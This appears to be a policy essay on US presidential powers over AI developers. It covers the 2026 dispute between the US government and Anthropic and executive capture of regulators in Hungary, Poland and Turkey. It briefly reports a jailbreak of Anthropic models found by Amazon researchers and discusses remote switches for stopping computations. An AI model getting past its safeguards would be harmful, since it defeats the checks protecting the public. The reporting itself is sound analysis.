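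A president may be able to rely on a weak legal basis for a while. The Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions made under it from the usual court review of federal agencies. A company can argue that the Commerce Department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, but it can't bring the standard claim that a decision was arbitrary.

Export law gives the president no authority over Americans' use of American models. The June order cut off American users only because Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its customers by nationality. A company that could might keep its domestic business, and such an order would have little effect on a company with no foreign customers or staff.

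### Sanctions and blacklists

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 lets a president who has declared an emergency over a foreign threat block transactions in which foreigners have an interest. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia, imposed under the Act, already cover some cloud services. Biden's 2023 AI order also used the Act, directing the Commerce Department to propose rules that would make American cloud companies report foreigners who trained large models that might help with cyberattacks (section 4.2(c), Federal Register, 2023).

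An asset freeze under IEEPA can also shut down an American organization. In 2006 the Treasury froze the assets of KindHearts, an Ohio charity, while it investigated possible links to Hamas. A federal judge ruled in 2009 that the freeze had violated the charity's constitutional rights, but by then the charity had been unable to operate for more than three years. The president would need some foreign connection to do this to an AI company, though many have foreign investors or customers.

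The Berman Amendment limits the Act by barring controls on "informational materials", and the plaintiffs in a lawsuit filed in June 2026 argue that this protects a model and its answers. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs, which struck down the core of President Trump's emergency tariffs. Rozenshtein takes the ruling as a sign that courts will be sceptical when the executive claims vast authority from ambiguous text, which would also count against ambitious uses of the DPA. But the ruling came about a year after the first of those tariffs, and it left intact the power to block transactions, which is the part of IEEPA that a president would use against an AI company.

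A separate procurement law lets the defence secretary label a supplier a "supply chain risk" and exclude it from sensitive military systems if an adversary might sabotage those systems through the supplier's products. The secretary can also tell contractors on those systems not to use the supplier. Rozenshtein called the Pentagon's attempt to apply this label to Anthropic legally dubious. The label gives the government no control over ordinary commercial sales, but cautious contractors may drop the company from their other work too.

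### Acting without a statute

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his Commerce Secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. No statute authorized the seizure, and in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that Truman lacked the power to order it.

Justice Jackson wrote the most influential opinion, eight years after his dissent in Korematsu. He reasoned that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized an action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and at its "lowest ebb" when the president acts against Congress's will. Congress had rejected a proposal in 1947 to let presidents seize factories in labour disputes, so Truman's power was at its weakest.

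*Youngstown* would be the main obstacle to a president who tried to take over an AI company's data centres without a statute authorising it. The case also supports both sides of the argument over new AI controls. If Congress passed an AI licensing law with strict limits, a president's legal position would be weakest when breaking those limits and strongest when refusing a licence within them, even for bad reasons that are hard to prove.

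Truman also had a lawful alternative in the DPA's original Title II, since expired, which let the president requisition property under certain conditions. His lawyers argued that this procedure was too slow for the crisis, and he instead claimed a power without conditions. The episode gives some reason to doubt that a statute with written limits will channel a president's actions. The Court ruled against Truman 55 days after the seizure, and he gave the mills back.

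### What new controls would add

Existing law gives the president broad authority over AI companies, but little information about who is doing what and few precise ways to enforce an order. New controls could supply both the information and more precise enforcement. In the table below, a "remote switch" is a mechanism in chips or data centres that lets officials stop a computation without the owner's help.

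| Existing power | What it allows | What it lacks | What a new control would supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPA Title VII | Mandatory surveys, inspections and testimony | An up-to-date, verified list of who has compute | **Register:** a permanent list, including owners officials didn't know about |
| DPA Title I, priority orders | Use of a model before other customers | Any way to stop a model | **Licence:** power to refuse training or release |
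| DPA Title I, compelled contracts and allocation | Perhaps a model without contractual limits; perhaps diversion of compute | Settled legal meaning; knowledge of which chips serve whom | **Register:** the location and users of each cluster. **Licence:** conditions on a model before training |
| Export controls | Immediate, secret limits on foreign access | Authority over American users; clear coverage of remote use | **Licence:** control over domestic release |
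| IEEPA | Blocking of transactions with a foreign interest | Authority over purely domestic activity | **Licence:** control with no foreign link or declared emergency |
| Supply-chain-risk label | Exclusion from sensitive military systems | Control over commercial sales | **Licence:** control over sales to anyone |
| Action without a statute | Very little, if Congress has refused the power | Legal authority; people willing to carry out the order | **Remote switch:** the physical means to act before a court rules |

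How much damage each control adds depends on the target. A register adds little against OpenAI or Anthropic, because officials already know where to find them. It adds much more against a university, a newspaper or a small company that runs its own models and is unknown in Washington.

A president can already put heavy pressure on the largest developers, because they have foreign users, foreign staff and often government contracts. A licence would therefore also matter less for them than it first appears to, since it would mainly add control over purely domestic work. A licensing law with public criteria would make these developers safer only if Congress narrowed the export power in the same bill.

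A remote switch would add the most to a president's powers, because all the existing ones depend on someone at the company carrying out the order. People there can delay, sue, resign or complain to journalists. Existing powers are also imprecise, and the worldwide withdrawal of two popular models was impossible to hide. With a switch, officials could stop a single data centre for a few hours and call it a fault. That precision would help officials stop a dangerous system running there, but it would equally help a president frighten one company without anyone else noticing.

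## The 2026 confrontations between the US government and AI companies

Between February and July 2026, the US government used or threatened to use several of these powers against AI companies. It threatened Anthropic with the DPA, barred the company's products from Pentagon work, and then used export law in a way that took its two newest models offline worldwide. Officials described these actions as protecting national security, while critics saw much of what the government did as punishment.

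### The Pentagon's ultimatum

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), they then failed to agree on how the military could use Claude, Anthropic's family of models. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance inside the United States, while the Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes.

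Both positions are reasonable. A military can't easily plan around a supplier that may refuse a lawful task. But what counts as lawful can change with the government, so the Pentagon's terms would have let a later administration widen the permitted uses by changing the law, or just its interpretation. Anthropic asked for a limit that didn't depend on who was in office.

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei. Officials gave the company until that Friday to accept the Pentagon's terms. They threatened that, if it refused, they would declare it a supply-chain risk and invoke the Defense Production Act to use its software without its agreement, according to people familiar with the meeting cited in Bloomberg Law's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026).

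These threats are hard to reconcile, since the label implies that Claude is too risky for the military to use and the DPA threat implies that the military can't do without it. Threatening both at once suggests that officials mainly wanted leverage.

Amodei refused. President Trump and Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security, and the Pentagon labeled the company a supply chain risk (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The Pentagon relied on two legal provisions, so Anthropic challenged the label in two courts, one in San Francisco and one in Washington.

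The label did not ruin Anthropic, which investors valued at $965 billion in May (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). A smaller supplier that depended on defence contracts might not have survived the months before a ruling.

### A promise not to license

The White House was meanwhile preparing a policy for all the leading developers. President Trump postponed an early version, saying he didn't want to threaten America's lead over China. On June 2 he signed a scaled-back version, Executive Order 14409. Press reports cited by Just Security describe a long argument over how early the government should see a new model, which ended with the lead time being cut from 90 days to 30. David Sacks, the White House's chief AI adviser, was responsible for the clause saying that the order does not establish licensing. Sacks wanted to avoid "regulatory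 capture" by the biggest AI companies, according to Axios' *Scoop*.

The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), applies that clause only to its section on frontier models, and a later clause preserves whatever authority agencies already have by law. The Commerce Department could therefore still demand a licence under export law without contradicting the order. The order also creates no enforceable rights against the government, so a company that relied on the promise could not sue to enforce it.

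### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both use the same underlying model, which Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against such use and was available to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for cyber defence.

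The government soon learned that researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way past a model's safeguards. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026), a War on the Rocks commentary, describes a 24-hour scramble. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. On Friday, June 12, at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign person could use either model, wherever that person lived.

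An administration official told Axios that another company's report of a jailbreak had alarmed officials, who asked Anthropic to pause the release and sent the letter only after that request failed. The official thought the model had to stay locked down until the government's own security was stronger, which might take a few weeks. Bove, citing Politico, also says Amodei resisted requests that Anthropic voluntarily take Fable 5 off the market.

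This is a serious argument. If only safeguards prevent the public from using an expert hacking tool, a way around them could let anyone use it. A pause of a few weeks would have given defenders time to repair important systems, and officials did make a request before issuing an order.

Anthropic answered the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. It called the flaw narrow and said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could already do what the report described. It added that nobody had found a universal jailbreak (one that opens up a wide range of dangerous abilities), despite thousands of hours of testing by the US government, a British government institute and others. Anthropic argued that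 no developer could release a new frontier model if officials treated every narrow flaw this way.

After two more weeks of work on the report, Anthropic repeated its main claim in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), that several less capable models, including a Chinese one, matched the results that had alarmed the government. If so, the order did little for security, because anyone could get those results from another model still on sale.

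The evidence for this comes almost entirely from Anthropic, which had a great deal of money at stake, but the government published nothing to contradict it. In July, Rasser still found it unclear whether any third party had checked Amazon's claims. The two sides' descriptions of the problem don't quite match, since the official described a jailbreak of Mythos to Axios, while Anthropic described one affecting Fable 5.

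Anthropic's reply also does not address part of the government's worry. The company had written that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually, so an official could reasonably take an early, narrow failure as a warning and want a delay before the worse one happened. But this reasoning would justify delaying any very capable model from any company, and the letter went only to Anthropic.

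### How a partial order became a total shutdown

Lutnick's letter restricted only foreign nationals' access to the models, as CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so the company withdrew both models from all customers that night. The research firm Gartner believed that no government had ever blocked an AI model that customers were already using, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*.

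Whether officials wanted this result is disputed. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that they tried to stop the release for everyone, and chose export law knowing that Anthropic could comply only by shutting down completely. The official's remark to Axios that the model had to stay "locked down" fits this reading, because a ban on foreigners alone would have left it available to anyone in the United States with a citizen's account. But officials acting within 24 hours may not have considered how Anthropic would tell foreign users from citizens.

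A developer could protect itself from a repeat by checking every customer's passport, so that an order against foreigners would affect only foreigners. But the developer would then hold a list of who uses its models and where they come from. A government could demand that list under the DPA's information powers and may use it for another kind of control.

### What Anthropic gave to get its models back

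The government relaxed the restrictions in stages. On June 26 it let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on June 30, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1. Lutnick wrote on X that the government had been working with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests.

Anthropic had in the meantime trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless requests. It also announced several commitments to the government:

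- early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that officials can test both before a broad release;
- prompt warnings about significant jailbreaks and misuse;
- staff and a "significant" amount of computing power for government testing and research;
- work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Commerce dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. The commitments may well make its models safer, and some continue work the company had been doing for nearly two years, but they also go further than the early access that the June 2 order had asked developers to offer. The agreement was hardly voluntary in the ordinary sense, because Anthropic had just lost its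 newest products for 18 days, and especially because, as Bove notes, it is preparing to sell shares to the public.

Critics thought officials might misuse AI controls by, for example, extracting concessions from a company that needed their approval. In the June episode, whatever the officials' motives, Anthropic needed their approval and made concessions to get it. The concessions were about security, and nobody has reported a demand for money or political favours. But the officials had published no standard for Anthropic to meet, so they could have asked for something else.

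*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that by July 1 the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, and that OpenAI did so at first. No export letter to OpenAI has become public. OpenAI may have agreed with the government about the risk, but it had also just seen a competitor refuse a similar request and lose two models. Once officials have used a power against one company, a request may be enough to get the next one to comply.

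### A framework that outsiders cannot read

The June 2 order gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary review with AI developers. The White House announced on August 3 that the framework was finished. Wang (2026) reports in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House did not release the document or the testing measures, or say when companies would start using the framework.

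Officials had shown some companies more of the framework than the public had seen. Stan (2026) writes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that officials had largely left developers of open-source models out of this preview. Large companies could therefore plan their releases around rules that smaller competitors had never read. A coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups criticized the framework and wanted it published.

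Protect Democracy requested the framework on August 7 under the Freedom of Information Act and later sued. In September it narrowed its request to a few essentials, including the framework's text, its legal basis and the identity of the "trusted partners". On October 30 the government withheld all 30 records it had found, totalling 60 pages, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). The framework itself is a seven-page Word document dated July 31. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the refusal came despite a September agreement between the two sides.

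The government cited exemptions for classified information, material protected by other statutes, and privileged documents such as internal deliberations. The government has a good reason to keep part of this secret, because a developer who knew the exact cyber test could train a model to score just below the threshold. But the June 2 order calls only for the test to be classified. Publishing the deadlines, the way officials choose partners, or any route of appeal would not help a hacker. The privilege exemption also seems hard to apply to a finished document that officials have previewed to companies.

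The framework apparently remained secret in early December, and the administration has meanwhile relied on promises. In late September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" built around independent audits and internal controls, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. On December 3, company leaders and the chairs of the president's AI task force set deadlines for the accord's four main goals. Companies should hire outside safety auditors by the end of December, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

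A later president could misuse the accord even though nobody can enforce it in court. The next administration will inherit companies accustomed to negotiating releases with the White House, and there is no public record of the limits on what the White House may ask.

### Two courts disagree about the Pentagon

The supply-chain cases moved more slowly than the dispute over Fable 5. In August a federal judge in San Francisco ruled that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for criticizing the Pentagon's views on the use of AI. The ruling covered one of the two designations.

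On September 25 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which rested on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. Writing for the majority, Judge Gregory Katsas found that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" so that it wouldn't perform national-security work the Pentagon believed the contract allowed. Judge Neomi Rao joined the opinion and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and can bar contractors from using it for defence work.

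On this reasoning, a developer that builds its own limits into a model can become a security risk even if it means the country no harm. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. It also argues that the secretary failed to provide the notice and chance to respond that Congress had required. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) describes both arguments.

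Other critics dispute how the judges read the statute. Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) argues that they relied on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling, although Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, warns that government contractors can no longer be sure what counts as a supply-chain risk.

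The full court had not answered by November 20. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicts that it will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small basis for a forecast. Even if Morse is right, the label will have been in force for most of a year before the judges reconsider it.

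The dispute is a useful test of written limits because Congress had already put some into this statute. It had specified what kind of risk justified excluding a supplier and, on Anthropic's reading, required the government to hear the supplier first. The Pentagon acted immediately, citing urgency, and two of three judges accepted that. An official claimed an emergency and judges were reluctant to second-guess it, all without anyone ignoring a court or repealing a law. The same is likely to happen under any AI statute that lets officials act first in a crisis.

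### The Chokepoint State

*Just Security*'s June essay on the executive order describes this style of government in general terms as the "Chokepoint State". Its officials organize their work around controlling chokepoints, which they use to reward allies, punish enemies and set rules. They prefer broad discretion to formal rulemaking and try to avoid court review. Where they can't compel people, they ally with private companies that expect to gain.

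The author thinks these techniques predate Trump but have spread faster under him. His administration's earlier Compact for Higher Education, for example, offered universities privileged access to federal money if they accepted new obligations.

The June 2 order would work similarly, rewarding "trusted partners" with early access. According to the essay, large developers will probably like this because, as long as they trust their influence in Washington, they may gain more from influencing how officials use their discretion than from a law that treats everyone alike. Smaller companies would have to court the agencies, as the law firm A&O Shearman was already advising clients to do.

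Just Security published this analysis before Lutnick's letter, so later events partly test it. Its prediction about insiders was largely accurate, because the big companies saw the framework while most open-source developers did not. It also predicted that the courts would immediately block any mandatory licensing scheme without at least a plausible basis in statute. Export law gave Commerce a plausible basis, and the restrictions ended before the courts fully tested it.

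The essay did not predict that the first company harmed would be a leading one. Anthropic was the kind of insider the order seemed designed to reward. Government testers had examined Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but that cooperation did not protect the company. Leading companies may have overestimated how safe it is to depend on officials' goodwill, which could give them a selfish reason to want published rules after all.

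### What this does to the two positions

The June episode is evidence against the claim that refusing to build AI controls protects anyone from them. The United States had no licensing law, compute register or kill switch, and the president had disclaimed licensing ten days earlier. Officials still used a single letter to cut off every user in the world from two models within hours. So *d*, the damage a new control would add, looks smaller for the largest developers than it did in January.

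Opponents of new controls can still reply that the letter was clumsy and conspicuous and that it worried friendly governments, which may help explain why it lasted only 18 days. A licensing office could have refused Fable 5 before its launch, when there were no customers to complain. But the letter's short duration is less reassuring after OpenAI's case, because the government limited GPT-5.6 without, as far as anyone knows, using any formal power.

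Supporters of written rules can cite the charge of retaliation. *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory* (Noble and McSherry, 2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, calls the administration's approach haphazard at best and unconstitutional at worst. Transformer found it hard to tell whether officials feared the model or wanted to crush a company they disliked.

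There is evidence for both readings. The government was already fighting Anthropic in court, gave no public explanation, and did not restrict other models that could reportedly do the same things. But the warning came from Amazon, which has invested heavily in Anthropic and had no obvious wish to harm it. Officials also lifted the controls within weeks and then made a comparable request to OpenAI, which had no such quarrel with the Pentagon. Personal hostility may have affected how harshly officials acted, but it probably doesn't explain the whole episode.

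A published standard would have made this much easier to judge. Outsiders could have asked whether the flaw in Fable 5 met the standard, and whether GPT-5.5 met it too. A standard would also have helped honest officials, who had no way to prove their honesty. Small Wars Journal (2026) notes the irony that the government had used the power Amodei wanted it to have, but without the safeguards.

### Why "seizure" is disputed

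The San Francisco ruling comes closest to an official finding of executive seizure, because the judge decided that the Pentagon had used a security label to punish criticism. But the D.C. Circuit upheld the parallel label, and both disputes may continue.

Whether the word fits the June letter depends on facts the government has not disclosed. If officials mainly feared that foreign hackers would use the jailbreak, they used export law for roughly its normal purpose, though more broadly than ever before. If they wanted to keep Fable 5 from Americans too, or to punish Anthropic for its defiance in February, they used the law for a different purpose. A court might have forced them to explain their reasons, but Anthropic chose to negotiate and got its models back, probably sooner than it would have by suing.

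While the Pentagon was calling Anthropic a risk to its systems, its own National Security Agency was bringing in about six of the company's engineers to help it use Mythos, according to a *Financial Times* report cited by Small Wars Journal. This suggests that the Pentagon objected to Anthropic's terms more than to its technology, though it doesn't prove bad faith, since one agency may accept a risk that another won't.

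The word "seizure" also suggests a larger scale than these events support. Nobody took over Anthropic's data centres or used its models against the president's opponents, and the November elections went ahead normally. If what happened in June was a seizure, it was small and reversible, and the evidence on single abuses suggests that this kind is common. It matters to later presidents mostly in practical terms, because they now know that a letter is enough to remove a model, that the company will probably negotiate, and that they need not publish their reasons.

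## How elected governments captured regulators in Hungary, Poland and Turkey

People who fear that a president would misuse AI controls often suggest giving them to an independent agency, whose head serves a fixed term and can't be fired merely for displeasing the government. Hungary, Poland and Turkey all had agencies like this, and their elected governments brought some of them under the governing party's control, mostly with statutes and decrees. This is regulatory capture by the executive, rather than the more familiar capture by the regulated industry.

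### Hungary after 2010

Viktor Orbán's Fidesz party and a small ally won about 53% of the vote in April 2010. Hungary's electoral system gave them just over two-thirds of the seats in the single-chamber parliament, enough to amend the constitution on their own.

That summer parliament merged the telecommunications and broadcasting regulators into one authority, which ended the terms of their leaders. The prime minister appointed the new authority's head to a nine-year term. In October, less than five months after Fidesz took office, parliament elected the same person to chair the authority's Media Council, along with four other members, all for nine years. The law required a two-thirds vote for these posts, which normally forces a government to bargain with the opposition, but Fidesz had two-thirds on its own and filled all five seats with its nominees.

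The Media Council could fine broadcasters and decide who got a frequency. In 2020 it refused to renew the licence of Klubrádió, a talk station critical of the government, because the station had broken rules on reporting how much Hungarian music it played. Klubrádió lost its frequency in February 2021. A hostile AI licensing office could similarly refuse to renew a developer's licence because it filed a safety report late.

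In 2021 the Council's chair resigned about a year early, a few months before an election that Fidesz might have lost. This let the government choose a successor whose term would run until 2030.

Hungary also had a data protection commissioner, András Jóri, whose six-year term was due to end in September 2014. Parliament ended it early, without formally dismissing him, by adopting a new constitution and a new privacy law. These replaced the commissioner with a new authority on January 1, 2012, and made no provision for Jóri to finish his term. The head of the new authority was given a nine-year term.

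The EU Court of Justice ruled in April 2014 that Hungary had acted unlawfully by ending Jóri's term early. The court held that a country may reorganize its data protection authority but must let the person in office serve the full term. Otherwise, officials who could lose their jobs in a reorganization might obey the government to avoid one. When the court ruled, Jóri's term had less than six months left. He did not return, and the new authority and its head stayed in place.

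### Poland after 2015

Poland's Law and Justice party (PiS) won the October 2015 parliamentary election with 38% of the vote and a narrow majority of seats. It could pass ordinary laws, and President Andrzej Duda, who came from the party, would sign them. But it never had the votes to amend the constitution.

Poland's constitution provides for a broadcasting regulator, the National Broadcasting Council, so the governing party, PiS, couldn't abolish it. Instead, PiS took away the council's power to choose the boards of public television and radio. A stopgap law in January 2016 ended the board members' terms and let the treasury minister choose their replacements. The minister immediately put a former PiS politician in charge of public television. That summer, another law gave the power over the boards to a new National Media Council, and the governing majority in the lower house chose three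 of its five members. The National Broadcasting Council kept its offices and licensing powers but no longer had any say over who ran public television.

On December 13, 2016, Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled that excluding the regulator in this way was unconstitutional. The government ignored the ruling, and about a week later it gained control of the Tribunal too.

The fight over the Tribunal had begun just before the 2015 election, when the previous government's majority elected five judges, although two of the seats would not open until December, when the new parliament would already be sitting. PiS had a fair complaint about those two, but the new parliament cancelled all five elections and chose five judges of its own. Duda swore in four of the new judges overnight, hours before the Tribunal ruled that three of the original judges were valid. Parliament then passed a law that required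 13 of the 15 judges to sit on major cases and to reach decisions by a two-thirds majority. The Tribunal struck down the law in March 2016, and the government refused to publish the judgment in the official journal. The Tribunal's president resisted until his term ended in December. Duda then appointed a successor whom PiS had chosen.

### Turkey after 2018

Turkey made its central bank independent in 2001, after a financial crisis, and gave its governor a five-year term. This arrangement lasted through almost sixteen years of government by Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's party. In a 2017 referendum, voters narrowly approved replacing the parliamentary system with a strong presidency. When the new system took effect in July 2018, decrees removed the governor's five-year term from the central bank law and let the president alone appoint the governor.

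Erdoğan dismissed the governor, Murat Çetinkaya, a year later and told members of his party that Çetinkaya had not followed instructions on interest rates. He dismissed the next governor in November 2020 and that governor's successor, Naci Ağbal, in March 2021, two days after a large rate increase. Inflation passed 85% in 2022. Erdoğan let new appointees raise rates sharply only after he won re-election in 2023.

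Turkey's Constitutional Court annulled some of the 2018 provisions on the central bank governor's post in 2024, almost six years after they took effect. By then, economic pressure had already changed the government's policy. An AI regulator probably couldn't count on similar pressure, because delaying a licence application doesn't weaken the currency.

### How they did it

The three governments relied on a small number of methods:

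- **Changing who appoints.** Turkey's decrees are the plainest example. In Hungary, Fidesz also took over the nomination of Constitutional Court judges. A committee with one member from each party had done this, and Fidesz replaced it with one based on each party's share of seats.
- **Abolishing or merging the office.** This removed Jóri and the old broadcasting regulators without any need to accuse them of misconduct.
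- **Creating a parallel body.** Poland used this against a regulator that the constitution protected.
- **Cutting the budget.** At the end of 2010, Hungary's parliament took away nearly all the funding of the Fiscal Council, an independent budget watchdog that had criticized the government's figures. Its staff lost their jobs.
- **Capturing the court that would object.** Between 2010 and 2013, Fidesz added four seats to Hungary's Constitutional Court, filled them, and restricted its power to review budget laws. PiS did not get as much control over Poland's constitution, but it did get the Tribunal.

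All of these would work against an AI regulator set up by statute. For example, a government could merge the office that tests models into a friendlier ministry and call the merger an efficiency measure.

| Target | Time from taking office to control | What slowed the government |
|---|---|---|
| Hungary's media regulators | Under 5 months | Very little |
| Hungary's data protection commissioner | 19 months | The need to create a replacement office |
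| Poland's public broadcasters | Under 2 months | Very little |
| Poland's Constitutional Tribunal | 13 months | The judges' fixed terms and their own rulings |
| Turkey's central bank | Almost 16 years | The 2001 law, dependence on foreign investors, and the need for a referendum |

The Turkish figure overstates how well legal protection worked, since for much of that time Erdoğan's government wanted investors' confidence and had its own reasons to leave the central bank alone. It dismissed a governor within a year of gaining the power to do so. In the other cases, fixed terms delayed capture by between a few weeks and about a year and a half. A delay that short helps if an election or a court ruling is due soon, but it does little to protect a control that may last for decades.

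### Poland's attempt at repair

PiS lost its majority in October 2023, and a coalition under Donald Tusk took office that December. The new government had 248 of the 460 seats in the lower house, but it needed 276 to override a presidential veto, and Duda was still president. It therefore couldn't repeal the National Media Council law.

The culture minister bypassed that council, much as PiS had bypassed the constitutional one. The minister dismissed the boards of public television and radio by acting as the state's representative at the companies' shareholder meetings. When Duda vetoed money for the companies, the minister put them into liquidation, which kept them running under a manager the government had chosen. Even some lawyers who had opposed PiS doubted that this was legal. The chair of the constitutional regulator, whom PiS's majority had installed in 2022 for a six-year term, then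 withheld the broadcasters' share of licence-fee money.

Duda's successor, Karol Nawrocki, won the presidency in 2025 with PiS's support, so PiS's opponents still faced a presidential veto. Poland's constitution, which had prevented PiS from completing its capture of the state, now also stopped its opponents from undoing what PiS had done.

### Hungary in 2026

On April 12, 2026, Hungarian voters removed Orbán after sixteen years and elected Tisza, a new party led by Péter Magyar, a former Fidesz member. Tisza won 70% of the seats with about 54% of the vote, almost exactly the same shares as Fidesz in 2022 (Sadurski 2026, *Magyar’s Constitutional Moment*). Fidesz had designed part of this electoral system to help itself. One of its rules, which gives bonus votes to the parties of winning local candidates, accounted for six of Tisza's 141 seats (Priebus 2026, *The 2026 Hungarian Parliamentary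 Elections*). Tisza would have reached a two-thirds majority (133 seats) without them.

Orbán's appointees were still in place after the election. *What Orbán's departure means for Hungary and for Europe* (Csaky, 2026) lists the president, the chief prosecutor, the heads of the central bank, audit office, media authority and highest court, and every judge on the Constitutional Court as former Fidesz politicians or loyal allies. Magyar had promised to restore the rule of law without violating it. On election night he called on several of them to resign, and he later set a deadline of May 31. All but a few lower-ranking officials ignored it.

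By July, Priebus reports, the government had used its majority to replace the heads of the media authority and four security services, among others. It also suspended the news service of public television and radio and closed the Sovereignty Protection Office, which Orbán's opponents regarded as a tool for intimidating critics. Under a new media law, regulators serve shorter terms, and the government and the opposition nominate equal numbers of them. Media experts see some merit in the law but warn that politicians still have a lot of influence.

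President Tamás Sulyok was the hardest case. Parliament could have removed him by impeachment with the Constitutional Court's agreement, but Orbán's appointees filled the court. Tisza instead proposed a constitutional amendment to end his term. Sulyok asked the Constitutional Court to examine the plan, and seven of its fifteen judges declared themselves partial. That left eight, two short of the quorum, so the court couldn't rule.

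Parliament passed the amendment by 139 votes to 6 on July 13 while Fidesz and its ally stayed away, according to New Vision's *Hungary approves constitutional amendment allowing president's removal* (2026). Sulyok signed it five days later, the last day allowed. ABC News' *Hungary’s president signs a constitutional amendment ending his term* (2026) quotes Orbán's response that "tyranny is no longer a threat, but a reality."

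Orbán had little credibility in making this complaint, but Human Rights Watch's *Hungary* (2026) had made a more careful version of it in June, warning that the plans to remove the president and the head of the Constitutional Court lacked due process safeguards. The amendment forces constitutional judges to retire at 70. Tisza can describe this as restoring the age limit that Fidesz abolished in 2013, but it also removes the court's president, whom Fidesz had installed in 2025. Fidesz says five constitutional judges lost their posts early, according to Gondola's *A Velencei Bizottság vizsgálja a Tisza-kormány joggyakorlatát* (2026).

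Sulyok had also asked for an opinion from the Venice Commission, which advises European governments on constitutional law. The commission at first planned to treat the request as urgent. Sereg (2026), in *Egyre több a kérdőjel Sulyok Tamás ügyében, a kormány lépése is bekavart*, reports that it then postponed the matter to October and now expects to adopt an opinion at its December 11–12 meeting. That is almost five months after Sulyok left office. Jóri waited longer, more than two years, for a ruling, but both delays were too long for the answer to affect who held the job.

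Whether Tisza is repairing the state or capturing it again depends mainly on whether its new rules also restrain Tisza. Some of them do, such as the eight-year limit on serving as prime minister and the rule giving the opposition half the nominations to the media bodies. But the eight-year limit counts time since 1990, which permanently bars Orbán from the office. A new twelve-year limit on members of parliament will affect Fidesz's veterans long before it affects Tisza's members, who are all newcomers. Some analysts worry about a "Fidesz 2.0", and Priebus says Tisza has copied several of Fidesz's habits, such as introducing important bills through individual members to avoid public consultation and rewriting them at the last minute.

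Tisza is also creating powers that later governments will inherit. New Vision reports that the amendment provides for removing a president who refuses to sign a constitutional amendment, so the next party with two-thirds of the seats may face one fewer obstacle. A new asset recovery office is meant to trace public money that Orbán's allies took. The draft law let it examine public contracts from the past twenty years, employ its own investigators and bring cases to court. Hungary probably needs an office like this, but a future Fidesz government could easily use it to investigate Tisza.

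### Locks that hold for everyone

Long terms and supermajority rules protect a captured regulator as much as an honest one. If a five-member AI commission has ten-year terms, with one seat opening every two years, a hostile government that follows the rules must wait four to six years to appoint a majority. But if it stays in power that long, its successor must wait just as long to win the majority back.

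In practice, the lock may delay a reforming successor more than the governments it was designed to stop. Governments that want to capture an agency are fairly willing to abolish it, ignore a ruling or swear in judges at night. A government that came to power promising to restore the rule of law has more reason to wait, and its own supporters will criticize it when it doesn't.

Entrenched officials can also push even a well-meaning government into using the methods it campaigned against. Before Magyar took office, Csaky noted that about €10 billion of EU money for Hungary would expire at the end of August unless the new government carried out reforms. If Orbán's appointees refused to cooperate, Magyar might have to rush constitutional changes instead of consulting widely as he had promised.

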